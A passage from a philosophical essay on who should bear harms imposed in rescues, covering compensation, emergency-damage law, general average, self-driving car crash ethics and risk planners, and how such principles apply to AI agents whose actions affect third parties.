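A helper also has to consider whether anyone will compensate the victim. Bazargan-Forward compares two cases in which a passer-by can save twelve people's arms by turning a trolley that will then sever one other person's arm. In the first, nobody involved will ever have the money to compensate her. In the second, the twelve could easily pool the money but will refuse. The injury is the same, but he thinks the refusal treats the victim as disposable, so the passer-by needs a stronger justification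 for turning the trolley. A large enough difference in harm can still justify turning it, as when the twelve would otherwise die and the victim would lose half a little finger.

The argument is most convincing when only the person who refuses stands to gain. If a woman in danger won't promise to compensate the bystander her bodyguard is about to injure, she can hardly complain when the bodyguard hesitates, because she could remove his reason for hesitating. The argument is less convincing when eleven of the twelve refuse and the last would gladly pay but can't afford to do it alone, because he might lose his arm just because the others are stingy.

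The 2026 paper draws a stronger conclusion from the necessity requirement. Throwing a grenade and then compensating the bystander does less harm than throwing it and not compensating him, so someone who could pay and doesn't has chosen a more harmful option than she needed to. Bazargan-Forward compares her to a diner who leaves a restaurant without paying. Neither eating there nor leaving was wrong in itself, but eating and then leaving without paying was. On this view, it may be undetermined whether the throw was part of a permissible course of action until she pays or fails to.

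It seems simpler to say that the throw was permissible and the later refusal to pay was wrong. Bazargan-Forward calls this arbitrary, because one could equally say that, given her refusal, she should not have thrown the grenade. But the order of events is a reason to prefer the first description. She could still have paid when she threw the grenade, but she can no longer undo the injury when the time comes to pay. If she sincerely meant to pay and changed her mind a year later, the change of mind seems to be what was wrong. Bazargan-Forward's argument works better against someone who has already decided not to pay, since when she throws the grenade she is choosing both to throw it and not to pay. Bazargan-Forward thinks others may even use proportionate force to stop such a person if they could not make her pay afterwards.

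### A ship, a dock and a borrowed umbrella

Courts have long had to decide who pays when someone reasonably damages another person's property in an emergency. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a case in which the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when an exceptional storm began. No tug could come, and leaving the dock would have been reckless. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each rope that broke or frayed, while the waves threw it against the dock and caused $500 of damage to the dock.

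The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately preserved the ship at the dock's expense. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the owner would have owed nothing. The court also compared the crew to a starving man who takes food to stay alive. He may do no moral wrong, but he should pay for the food when he can.

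Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis argued that the damage was an inevitable accident, and that a dock owner who makes contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. He also argued that it should not matter that the crew had replaced the ropes, because stronger ropes at the start would have had the same result. His contract argument is the stronger one, because the dock owner was in the business of mooring ships and could have charged for the risk, which most bystanders cannot do.

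Section 904 of the German Civil Code states a general rule for such cases. An owner may not stop others from damaging his property to avert a present danger if the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the damage to him, but he can claim compensation (de la Durantaye 2014, *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden*). The section doesn't specify who must pay. German courts hold the person who did the damage liable, while some scholars would make the person who benefited pay. This question did not arise in *Vincent*, because the shipowner was responsible for the damage and also gained from it.

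A different rule applies when the damaged thing is itself the danger. Under section 228, as translated in LawEuro's *Exercise of rights, self-defence, self-help* (2021), a person may damage it if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. If a man injures a dog that is attacking him, he normally owes its owner nothing unless he was to blame for the danger. If he grabs a stranger's umbrella and breaks it while fending the dog off, he owes the stranger for the umbrella. The danger must also greatly outweigh the damage to the umbrella before he may use it. German law thus protects an uninvolved person's property more strongly than a thing that poses a threat, even when neither owner is at fault.

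### Cargo thrown overboard

Maritime law has an older method, called general average, for people who face a danger together. When a ship's master deliberately and reasonably sacrifices part of the ship or its cargo to save the rest, the owners of the ship and cargo share the loss in proportion to the value each had at stake. Most shipping contracts now adopt a standard version, the York-Antwerp Rules.

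Suppose a ship is worth 6 million and carries two cargoes, worth 3 million and 1 million. In a storm, the master saves the ship by throwing the smaller cargo overboard. The loss is 1 million out of 10 million, so each owner bears a loss equal to 10 percent of the value of their own property.

| | Value at stake | Share of the loss | Left after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 6,000,000 | 600,000 | 5,400,000 |
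| Larger cargo | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Smaller cargo, thrown overboard | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |

The other two owners pay 900,000 to the owner of the lost cargo. He bears the remaining 100,000 himself, because otherwise he would be the only owner without a loss. The master can therefore throw out whatever is heaviest or easiest to reach without deciding whose business to ruin.

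General average spreads a loss only among those whose property was saved, so a bystander, such as the owner of cargo on another ship, pays nothing. If the endangered ship sinks anyway, there is normally nothing left from which to pay. The calculation uses values at the end of the voyage, so if a later accident destroyed 2 million of the larger cargo, the total would fall to 8 million and each share would rise to 12.5 percent.

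Dividing the harm in proportion to benefit also avoids a problem with equal shares. Suppose a rescue spares one hostage 100 units of harm and another 4, but causes 10 units. Equal shares would give each hostage 5 units, leaving the second worse off than without the rescue. Proportional shares would be about 9.6 units and 0.4. This method leaves both hostages better off as long as the rescue prevents more harm than it causes. They can divide the costs of a physical injury this precisely, though not the injury itself.

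### When payment cannot settle the matter

The dock owner in Duluth recovered his $500, but civilians often have a weaker legal claim when an army injures them. Scott T. Paul notes that international law gives them no right to compensation for incidental losses from lawful attacks. The United States has made "condolence payments" to some civilians its forces harmed, but Bazargan-Forward points out that these payments were meant partly to win local support. The payments were scarce or absent in places such as Mosul and Raqqa, where there were few American ground troops to benefit from that support.

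Death is the clearest limit on what compensation can do. If soldiers save the hostages by killing five neutral civilians, the hostages can support the bereaved families, but they can't take over the harm the five suffered. Roman jurists recognized this limit in general average, leaving the lives of free passengers out of the calculation because nobody could put a price on them. So the choice of whom to endanger matters most when the harm may be fatal. Prompt payment for food, shelter and medicine can still prevent some indirect deaths. Bazargan-Forward cites an estimate that recent wars caused about four of these for every direct death.

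Sometimes a government may not know which bereaved families to pay because investigators can't tell whose bomb killed their child. Bazargan-Forward argues that journalists with few resources have traced the victims of particular American airstrikes, so governments could do much better. When the evidence is still not enough, a government could pay according to the probabilities. If its bombs killed 20 of 40 people and nobody can tell which 20, it could pay each family half the full amount.

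Funding public projects is easier than compensating victims directly, but it doesn't settle what they are owed. In 2019 Congress allocated $10 million for war-affected civilians in Afghanistan through its aid agency, about 65 times what the Defense Department gave directly to people harmed there. Bazargan-Forward argues that a hospital doesn't compensate a man for the death of his child, even if his town badly needs the hospital. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* explains that the hospital's doctors can't simply treat the army's victims first, because medical impartiality requires them to treat patients according to need.

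Finally, the people who should pay may have no money. Bazargan-Forward thinks they then have no duty to pay, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A public fund could cover the loss, and people who believe that everyone should share the costs of bad luck would prefer one anyway. Without a fund, people who hold this view might split the loss between Defender and Bystander, so that Defender would pay $10,000 of a $20,000 loss to Bystander. But if Defender and Victim are both penniless, Bystander will bear all of it. A helper who knows in advance that no one will compensate Bystander must be able to justify the full injury.

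## Should a self-driving car put its passengers or outsiders at risk?

Engineers who program a self-driving car have to decide whom to put at risk long before a crash, without knowing who will be in the car or near it. A rescuer, by contrast, can usually see whom she is about to endanger. She can also often compensate that person afterwards, which may be impossible for the engineers because the person their decision harms may die.

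In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a man called Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car well maintained and updated. Freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can only hit Janey or take Jerry into a ravine, and each path carries a high risk of death. Kauppinen thinks the designers should have programmed the car to steer into the ravine by default.

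### Why the user should bear the risk

The argument has seven steps:

1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car is at least minimally responsible for creating a situation in which someone faces serious harm, provided that she chose to use it, knew or should have known of the risk, and had a reasonable alternative.
2. Anyone who is minimally responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
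3. So even a careful user is liable, to a low degree, if the risk leads to a crash.
4. Someone sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If either a liable person or a non-liable person must face a risk, a third party who can direct it must direct it towards the liable one, unless something else is at stake, such as a catastrophe or a special obligation.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party to the user and the sunbather.
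7. So the programmer must ensure that the car by default directs the risk, or a larger share of it, towards the user.

The second step adapts McMahan's view of the careful driver whose car goes out of control. It distinguishes option luck, which is the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which is all other luck. Kauppinen illustrates this with three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer towards him, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on her. If the three are instead marathon runners whom misleading signs have led off a closed course, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the man, because the runners had no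 way of knowing that they were running into traffic.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that a person whose self-driving car crashes has done nothing other users don't do, and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows only that the person isn't to blame. Jerry still chose a trip he knew might force a risk on somebody, and Janey did not. The objection is stronger when applied to financial costs because those costs, unlike Jerry's death, can be shared through insurance if all users take the same gamble.

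The sixth step matters because a driver might have an excuse that an engineer, whose own life is not at stake, lacks. Kauppinen leaves open whether a driver may let her car hit a sunbather if she could avoid it only by steering into a ravine, since morality may not demand that much of her. McMahan's paid bodyguard has a special duty to his employer but may not kill a bystander to save him, which counts against a manufacturer that claims a similar duty to its customers. Kauppinen would also forbid users to choose a setting that guarantees their own survival. He thinks asking people to accept a minute chance of dying in some future crash is much less demanding than asking them to accept almost certain death. That argument concerns the risk people face before a crash, so Jerry's liability still has to justify what happens to him once the crash begins.

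Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose its path at random, perhaps with a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry and a one-fifth chance of endangering Janey. He intends this as a substitute for sharing the harm, but sharing can reduce the total harm, whereas a lottery only decides who suffers it. If each path were certain to kill one person, about 80 users and 20 sunbathers would die in a hundred such crashes, instead of 100 users. Each of the 20 could object to dying for a trip she had no part in. Kauppinen's own reasons seem to support the simpler rule of always endangering the user.

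### How this differs from the beneficiary principle

Jerry also gains from the trip, so the beneficiary principle might give the same answer, but Kauppinen's argument depends on Jerry's choice rather than his gain. A seven-year-old whose parents put her in the car, for example, may benefit from the trip but isn't responsible for it.

The beneficiary principle also depends on which act one considers. If the relevant act is the trip, which is for Jerry's sake, he is the beneficiary and Janey is the bystander. If it is the last-second turn into the ravine, their positions are reversed, because the turn is for Janey's sake and Jerry would be safe without it. Christie's question of whether to assess a whole war or each attack raises the same difficulty. Kauppinen avoids it, because Jerry's responsibility for getting into the car is the same however one divides up what follows.

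Liability has a less welcome consequence when there are several passengers. Kauppinen puts the duty to shift risk towards liable people ahead of reducing harm. Unless something else overrides that duty, a car carrying four adults should go into the ravine to spare one sunbather. Rodin's claim that harms to several liable people should not be added together is plausible for fifty villains attacking one victim, but much less so for four careful commuters. If the commuters are only slightly liable, it would make more sense to discount the harm to them than to ignore their number.

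### Involved and uninvolved people

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, also defend special protection for outsiders, but without relying on the claim that passengers are liable. They are responding to Gogoll and Müller, who want the law to make every car minimize total harm. Gogoll and Müller argue that if owners could choose their own settings, each would do better with a car that protects its occupants, whatever the others chose. But if everyone chose such a car, they would all be worse off than if every car minimized harm. Gogoll and Müller add that nobody knows what position she will occupy in a future crash, so the rule with the fewest victims gives her the best chance of escaping harm.

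This is a version of the argument for pooling risks, and Hübner and White object that it would justify too much. In John Harris's "survival lottery", doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever her organs would save two or more patients. Everyone would be more likely to be saved by an organ than to be killed for one, but almost nobody thinks the doctors may do it. Hübner and White would therefore have a car minimize harm only among people already involved in a crash, without drawing in anyone else.

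They offer two ways to tell who is uninvolved. The first is based on Foot's distinction between the right not to be harmed and the right to be helped. On this test, someone is uninvolved if she would be unaffected were the car to take no action. The second is based on people's claims, and depends on whether someone could reasonably expect to be safe where she is, whether she chose to enter traffic, and whether she benefits from self-driving cars. This test comes from a 1976 example of Thomson's, in which a trolley is heading for five workmen who knew of the danger and receive extra pay for it. The mayor could turn the trolley towards a picnicker whom he invited to have lunch on the side track and assured that it was safe, but Thomson thinks he should not.

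Both tests usually protect people on a pavement or in a café, and Hübner and White don't choose between them. But the tests give different answers about Jerry and Janey. The car will hit Janey unless it turns, so under the first test she counts as involved and Jerry as uninvolved, and the car may run her over, which is hard to believe. The test treats the car's course as a natural event, although the car is on it only because Jerry wanted to go somewhere. Hübner and White acknowledge a related worry, that Foot would probably say the car does harm whichever way it goes, as she said of the tram. The test based on claims gives the more plausible answer, because Janey had every reason to think she was safe.

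A fixed constraint also has practical advantages. If a car never drives onto a pavement, other people can predict what it will do more easily than if it weighs harms and benefits afresh each time, and investigators can more easily work out why it crashed as it did.

### Passengers without alternatives, and outsiders who gain

Kauppinen's first step applies only to people with a reasonable alternative. He accepts that a driver is probably not liable at all if driving is the only way to get a heart attack patient to hospital in time. Many ordinary users may be in a similar position, so some of the people who gain most from self-driving cars are the least liable for using them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed, expected the cars to help people who can't drive. A blind woman who lives miles from the nearest bus stop,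 for example, may have no other way to see a doctor.

A car's software can't easily tell her from someone driving across town to try a new restaurant. If liability were the only reason to put the risk on passengers, a rule that did so for all of them would treat her unjustly. The beneficiary principle gives another reason, since she still gains from the trip and a sunbather doesn't. This reason applies to both her and the seven-year-old, though whether it is enough to justify her death is as doubtful as it was for the people in the valley.

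Another objection is that outsiders benefit too. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. They had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. If such cars replace human drivers, a pedestrian's risk falls sharply. Outsiders therefore do share the advantages, whereas Hübner and White classed them as uninvolved partly because they did not.

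But the pedestrian is safer only compared with being on a street full of human drivers. If a man who used to throw ten stones a day over his garden wall now throws one, the people walking past are better off, but they don't owe him anything. The passenger gets the same improvement in safety, plus a ride. Being safer also doesn't make a pedestrian responsible for the danger that remains, so Kauppinen's argument is unaffected. Although the benefit to outsiders is a strong reason to allow the cars on the road, it does little to justify making outsiders bear the risk of a particular crash.

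The hardest objection to apply in practice concerns pedestrians who are at fault. To treat the students and the lost runners differently, a car would have to recognize why they were in the road. Kauppinen thought this was impossible for cars of the near future, partly because cars in 2018 still sometimes misread traffic lights. Cars have improved since then, but even an excellent camera may not show in half a second whether three men are racing for fun or fleeing an attack, which would excuse them. As a compromise, Kauppinen considered making human drivers take over where collisions with people are likely. He expected this to cause more accidents overall, and Waymo's figures suggest it could cause many more.

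A rule against driving onto the footpath gives the same answer as Kauppinen's in the case of the students, without requiring anyone to know what they were thinking. In the case of the runners, he would think the rule gives the wrong answer, since the car would endanger three people instead of one. That counts against the rule, but if a person may kill a bystander only to save about five others, it isn't clear that the driver should have steered towards the man on the footpath in either case.

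### What buyers and the public want

A rule that puts passengers at risk could also defeat its purpose if nobody buys the cars. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in surveys from 2015 and 2016 that people wanted other people's cars to minimize harm but their own to protect whoever was inside. Hübner and White add that most respondents praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more people, but most would not buy one and would object to a law requiring them. The researchers warned that such a law might delay self-driving cars so much that it caused more deaths than it prevented.

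The same team then ran the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018. On a website, millions of people saw cartoon-like pictures of a car with two possible paths, each of which would kill somebody, and chose which path the car should take. For example, they might have to choose between killing three grandfathers and killing four toddlers. Their answers varied by country, including on whether to favour the young and whether someone who broke a traffic law should be more liable to be killed.

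These studies are dated, since most respondents can't have ridden in a driverless car. They are also poor evidence about uninvolved people because, as Hübner and White point out, the pictures used in this debate generally show everyone already on the road or stepping onto it. Harris, who devised the survival lottery, objects to the whole approach. He thinks societies should settle matters of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoons. He also thinks machines should not condemn some people to death as a kind of punishment. This last objection would count against Kauppinen only if being liable to harm meant deserving it, which Kauppinen denies.

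More recent research covers ordinary driving. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports that experts repeatedly stressed reducing risk and protecting vulnerable road users. They wanted cars to slow down in pedestrian zones and leave extra space when visibility was poor. However, a car that hesitates too long behind another vehicle can also create danger.

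The British government commissioned six public workshops in three places on whether self-driving cars should match a "careful and competent" human driver. Participants moderately supported this standard, and their support rose when they understood that the average driver doesn't meet it. In an earlier government consultation, 56 percent of respondents favoured the standard and 39 percent opposed it. Some people wanted a more ambitious standard. These answers don't show whether buyers would now accept a car that puts them at risk before a pedestrian, because the questions covered only how safely a car should drive.

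### What official bodies recommend and require

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving came close to Hübner and White's view. Its rules put human life above property and animals, and forbid any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition. They also forbid people who take part in creating traffic risks to sacrifice people who don't, which seems to protect Janey. But the commission refused to require drivers or users to give up their own lives, and it said that self-protection does not automatically come second to protecting the innocent.

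In one of the commission's examples, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid driving towards them only by going over a cliff. A human driver could decide whether to risk his own death, but in a highly automated car a programmer would have decided for him, and the commission was wary of that. It concluded that nobody could fully standardize a choice between one life and another. This is a good reason to avoid such situations, for example by driving slowly near children, but engineers still have to program the car to do something when such a situation arises.

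The commission did allow programming that reduces the number of victims, provided it lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a 14-member European Commission expert group set a different condition, that no category of road user, such as cyclists or passengers, should face more risk from a new model of car than from conventional driving. Regulators may also require cars to reduce large inequalities in how much harm each category suffers relative to its time on the road.

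To see how these conditions differ, suppose a city has 100 serious injuries a year among passengers and 100 among cyclists, although passengers spend ten times as many hours on the road. The table shows the injuries that would result if everyone switched to one of three self-driving models.

| | Passengers injured | Cyclists injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Model A | 40 | 90 | 130 |
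| Model B | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Model C | 105 | 5 | 110 |

Model C causes the fewest injuries, but it fails the expert group's test because it leaves passengers worse off than before. Models A and B both pass. The ratio of cyclists' to passengers' injury rates rises from 10:1 to about 22:1 under Model A and falls to about 7:1 under Model B, so the recommendation on inequality favours Model B. Read literally, the German condition requires a car to lower everyone's risk equally, which neither model does. That condition seems too strict, since it would rule out a car that made both groups much safer if cyclists gained more than passengers.

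The expert group treats a dilemma as an extreme case of managing risk. It would accept a car's behaviour in a crash if the car had followed the group's principles all along and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This gives manufacturers a workable standard, but the standard might permit either path for Jerry's car, which lost control in a freak event.

A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the British consultation, the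 system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China released a mandatory national safety standard in August 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make each authorized vehicle at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall. The government proposed ten draft principles and took comments on them until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government wants to test behaviours such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other road users.

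A benchmark of overall safety isn't enough to decide whether a self-driving car should favor passengers or outsiders. Two models might both be safer than a careful human driver, although one mainly protects passengers and the other cyclists. Regulators who care about the difference would have to look at each group's injuries separately, as the European expert group recommends.

### Software that divides risk

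A car distributes risk long before any crash, for instance through how much room it leaves a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that accounts for this. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user. When it can, it discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then follows the path with the best score and repeats the process a moment later.

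The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm she would suffer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates the harm from speed, mass, and the angle and place of impact, using American crash data, and it ignores age and gender. In normal driving, the cost of a path also includes discomfort and delay. When no acceptable path remains, only the risk cost counts:

risk cost = *w*₁ × *B* + *w*₂ × *E* + *w*₃ × *M* − *w*₁ × *R*

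The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ determine how much each part matters:

- *B* is the average risk to all road users, so a low value means little total risk.
- *E* is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
- *R* is a deduction for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs out illegally.

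The deduction resembles Kauppinen's view, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite him on the difficulty of judging responsibility. They assign a little responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. They also intend the planner never to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. This requires *R* to be an average, as *B* is, but their formula makes it a sum. With two road users, a person whose responsibility is 0.6 has a net weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in these two terms, so the terms would favor increasing his risk. Dividing *R* by the number of road users would fix this.

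Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users could not react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the risk to the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was much lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car, though there were few crashes to compare. Protecting outsiders may therefore add little risk for passengers, but the results don't show what the weights should be, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to public agreement.

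### Braking or swerving

Much depends on the weights, as a small example shows. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane and risk being hit from behind, or swerve towards a cyclist in the next lane.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Larger risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Swerve | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

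Swerving gives the smaller total, the smaller maximum and the smaller difference. So people who want to minimize harm, protect whoever is at greatest risk or make risks more equal should all choose it. But swerving also triples the cyclist's risk for the passenger's sake. If the cyclist's risk counts *k* times as much as the passenger's, braking is better when

0.010 + 0.002 × *k* < 0.002 + 0.006 × *k*

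which means that *k* must be greater than 2. The five-to-one ratio for harming a bystander would therefore favour braking, since swerving spares the passenger only two units of risk for each unit it adds to the cyclist's. Kauppinen's view presumably favours braking too, because a bicycle brings much less danger into traffic than a car. Hübner and White's two tests disagree. The cyclist would be largely unaffected if the car stayed in its lane, so the first test protects her. But she has chosen to enter traffic, so on the second she may count as involved, and the car should then minimize the total by swerving.

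The planner's choice can depend on a setting that looks purely technical, the power to which *M* is raised. Suppose the worst injury from braking would have a harm of 0.2 and the worst from swerving 0.6, because the car would hit the cyclist at speed. With equal weights and a power of 1, the total is 0.214 for braking and 0.608 for swerving, so the car brakes. At a power of 12, *M* contributes almost nothing, and the car swerves because the total for swerving is now lower, at about 0.010 against 0.014. The engineer who chooses the power therefore decides how much an unlikely but terrible injury to a cyclist should matter.

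The risk estimates may also favour the passenger. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that recent planners calculate risk only from the car's perspective, and finds that the risk from other road users' perspectives is generally different. The car's software plans the swerve, but the cyclist doesn't know it is coming, so she may not move out of the way. If her true risk from the swerve is above 0.010 instead of the estimated 0.006, braking has the smaller total even without extra weight for her safety.

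## What do these principles imply for an AI agent acting for a user?

Software that doesn't drive cars can also harm strangers. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a user by operating other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a server. Suppose a man asks his agent to find him somewhere to eat on Saturday. It reserves tables at ten restaurants, waits for him to choose one, and cancels the other nine on Saturday afternoon. He gets the dinner he wants, but nine restaurants have turned customers away to hold tables he didn't use, and none of them agreed to do that for him.

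The agent is the helper, the user is the beneficiary and the restaurants are bystanders. The user rarely specifies the method, which determines who bears the side effects. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes between Claude's principals and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should act on their behalf and give weight to their instructions. It should also give weight to the interests of other people, but it doesn't work for those people. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the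 other side but not represent that side's interests.

When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to do whatever is most beneficial, like a contractor who "won't violate safety codes that protect others". These two ideas can conflict, because doing what is most beneficial seems to mean minimizing total harm, but a contractor has to follow a safety code even when breaking it would spare his client more harm than it caused the neighbours.

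Askell and Carlsmith weigh a possible harm by its probability, severity, reversibility and breadth, and by whether Claude would cause it directly. They also consider consent, the vulnerability of the people involved, how responsible Claude would be, and whether the harm would happen anyway. They hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what it is told to do. Their list doesn't include whether the person harmed is also the person the act is meant to help. Consent comes closest, since their example is a user who wants information that could harm only himself.

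The firmest protections are against serious harms. Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. If a business's instructions conflict with a user's goals, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards following the business, unless that means "causing significant harm to third parties". Nine cancelled tables probably don't count as significant harm, so Claude would have to use its judgment.

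OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". Two of the other values concern outsiders more directly. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people the action affects.

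OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. According to an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), nobody can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle about side effects that asked models to minimize and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as possible. OpenAI revised this guidance in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company also moved the principle from root level to user level. He regrets the move, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

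The change makes sense when the user would suffer the side effect. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to clean up her desktop and it deletes all her files. She is entitled to tell it that she doesn't care about the files. But she can't waive strangers' protections, just as Victim can't accept a broken arm on Bystander's behalf. A single user-level principle for both kinds of side effect gives her a say over harms to other people that she has no right to accept.

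Other rules still limit what the user can authorize. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's commitments against uses such as violence and mass surveillance are unchanged, and that the root level now emphasizes not breaking the law or exposing private information. Another root-level rule requires the model to treat its side effects as real, even if a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Strangers are therefore least protected from lawful, fairly small harms, the kind most agents are likely to cause.

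### Five questions about a broken website

Ruth's bakery takes orders through a website, which a faulty update has brought down. The hosting company can't send an engineer for 48 hours. She tells her agent to get the site working. The agent can rebuild it from a backup, which will take four hours. Or it can move the site to a server that three other businesses use, which will restore it at once but take each of the other businesses' sites offline for an hour. Neither the law nor the hosting company's terms forbid the move, but the other businesses haven't agreed to it.

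The arguments about rescue suggest five questions for the agent, in this order:

1. Can it avoid the harm by asking someone, or by not acting?
2. Is it saving the user from a loss, or getting her something extra?
3. Could the user permissibly impose this cost herself?
4. Would she still be better off if she bore the cost?
5. Can anyone compensate the bystanders?

The order matters because asking or waiting may remove the problem, while compensation can only repair the damage.

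The agent could ask the hosting company for a spare server. It could also ask the three businesses whether they would mind being offline for an hour, perhaps at four in the morning. If they agree, it isn't imposing anything on them. It can't treat the harm as unavoidable until it has tried simple steps like these. It may need Ruth's permission first, because contacting the businesses would reveal that her site is down. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers what an agent legally bound to serve its user would have to do. On its account, such an agent would need the user's explicit permission before giving her information to outsiders, except in extraordinary circumstances.

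Asking questions also takes time. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks, and they warn that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. But doing nothing does much less harm here than at the precipice, where the infant would die. If the agent waits for the engineer, Ruth loses two days of orders and nobody else loses anything. The man who wants dinner loses even less, since his agent could reserve one table.

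It matters whether the agent is preventing a loss or securing a gain for its user. Ruth is losing orders she would otherwise have had, so the agent is rescuing her business in a small way. The diner risked only a narrower choice of restaurants, which is a poor reason to leave nine restaurants with empty tables.

An agent can disadvantage an outsider without doing a harm that needs a lesser-evil justification. If the agent takes the last table at a popular restaurant, another diner has to go elsewhere, but he had no claim to that table. An agent that negotiates a lower price for its user doesn't have to treat the seller's profit as equally important. Agents would be almost useless if they could never win a fair competition. The three businesses differ because the switch would interrupt a service they already have.

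Like McMahan's paid bodyguard, the agent gets no extra permission to harm bystanders from working for someone else, so it may harm them only where Ruth could permissibly do so herself. If the only alternative were to wait 48 hours, the switch would probably be permissible, because it would spare Ruth 48 hours and impose three on others, a ratio of 16 to 1. But she can also have the site rebuilt in four hours. Compared with rebuilding, the switch spares her four hours and still imposes three, which is far below McMahan's five-to-one ratio.

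At that ratio, the switch could interrupt the three businesses for no more than 48 minutes in total, or 16 minutes each. A ratio taken from cases of killing may be too strict for interruptions. People tolerate a delivery van blocking the street for a minute without asking whether it saved the driver five minutes. But a neighbour who disconnected three shops for an hour to avoid a four-hour repair of his own would need to justify it.

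Ruth will be offline for four hours if the agent rebuilds the site and 48 if it does nothing, so the rebuild leaves her much better off even if she bears all the harm. If the engineer were due in three hours, waiting would be better for her than the rebuild. That still wouldn't justify the switch, which would spare her three hours by taking three from other people, so she should wait.

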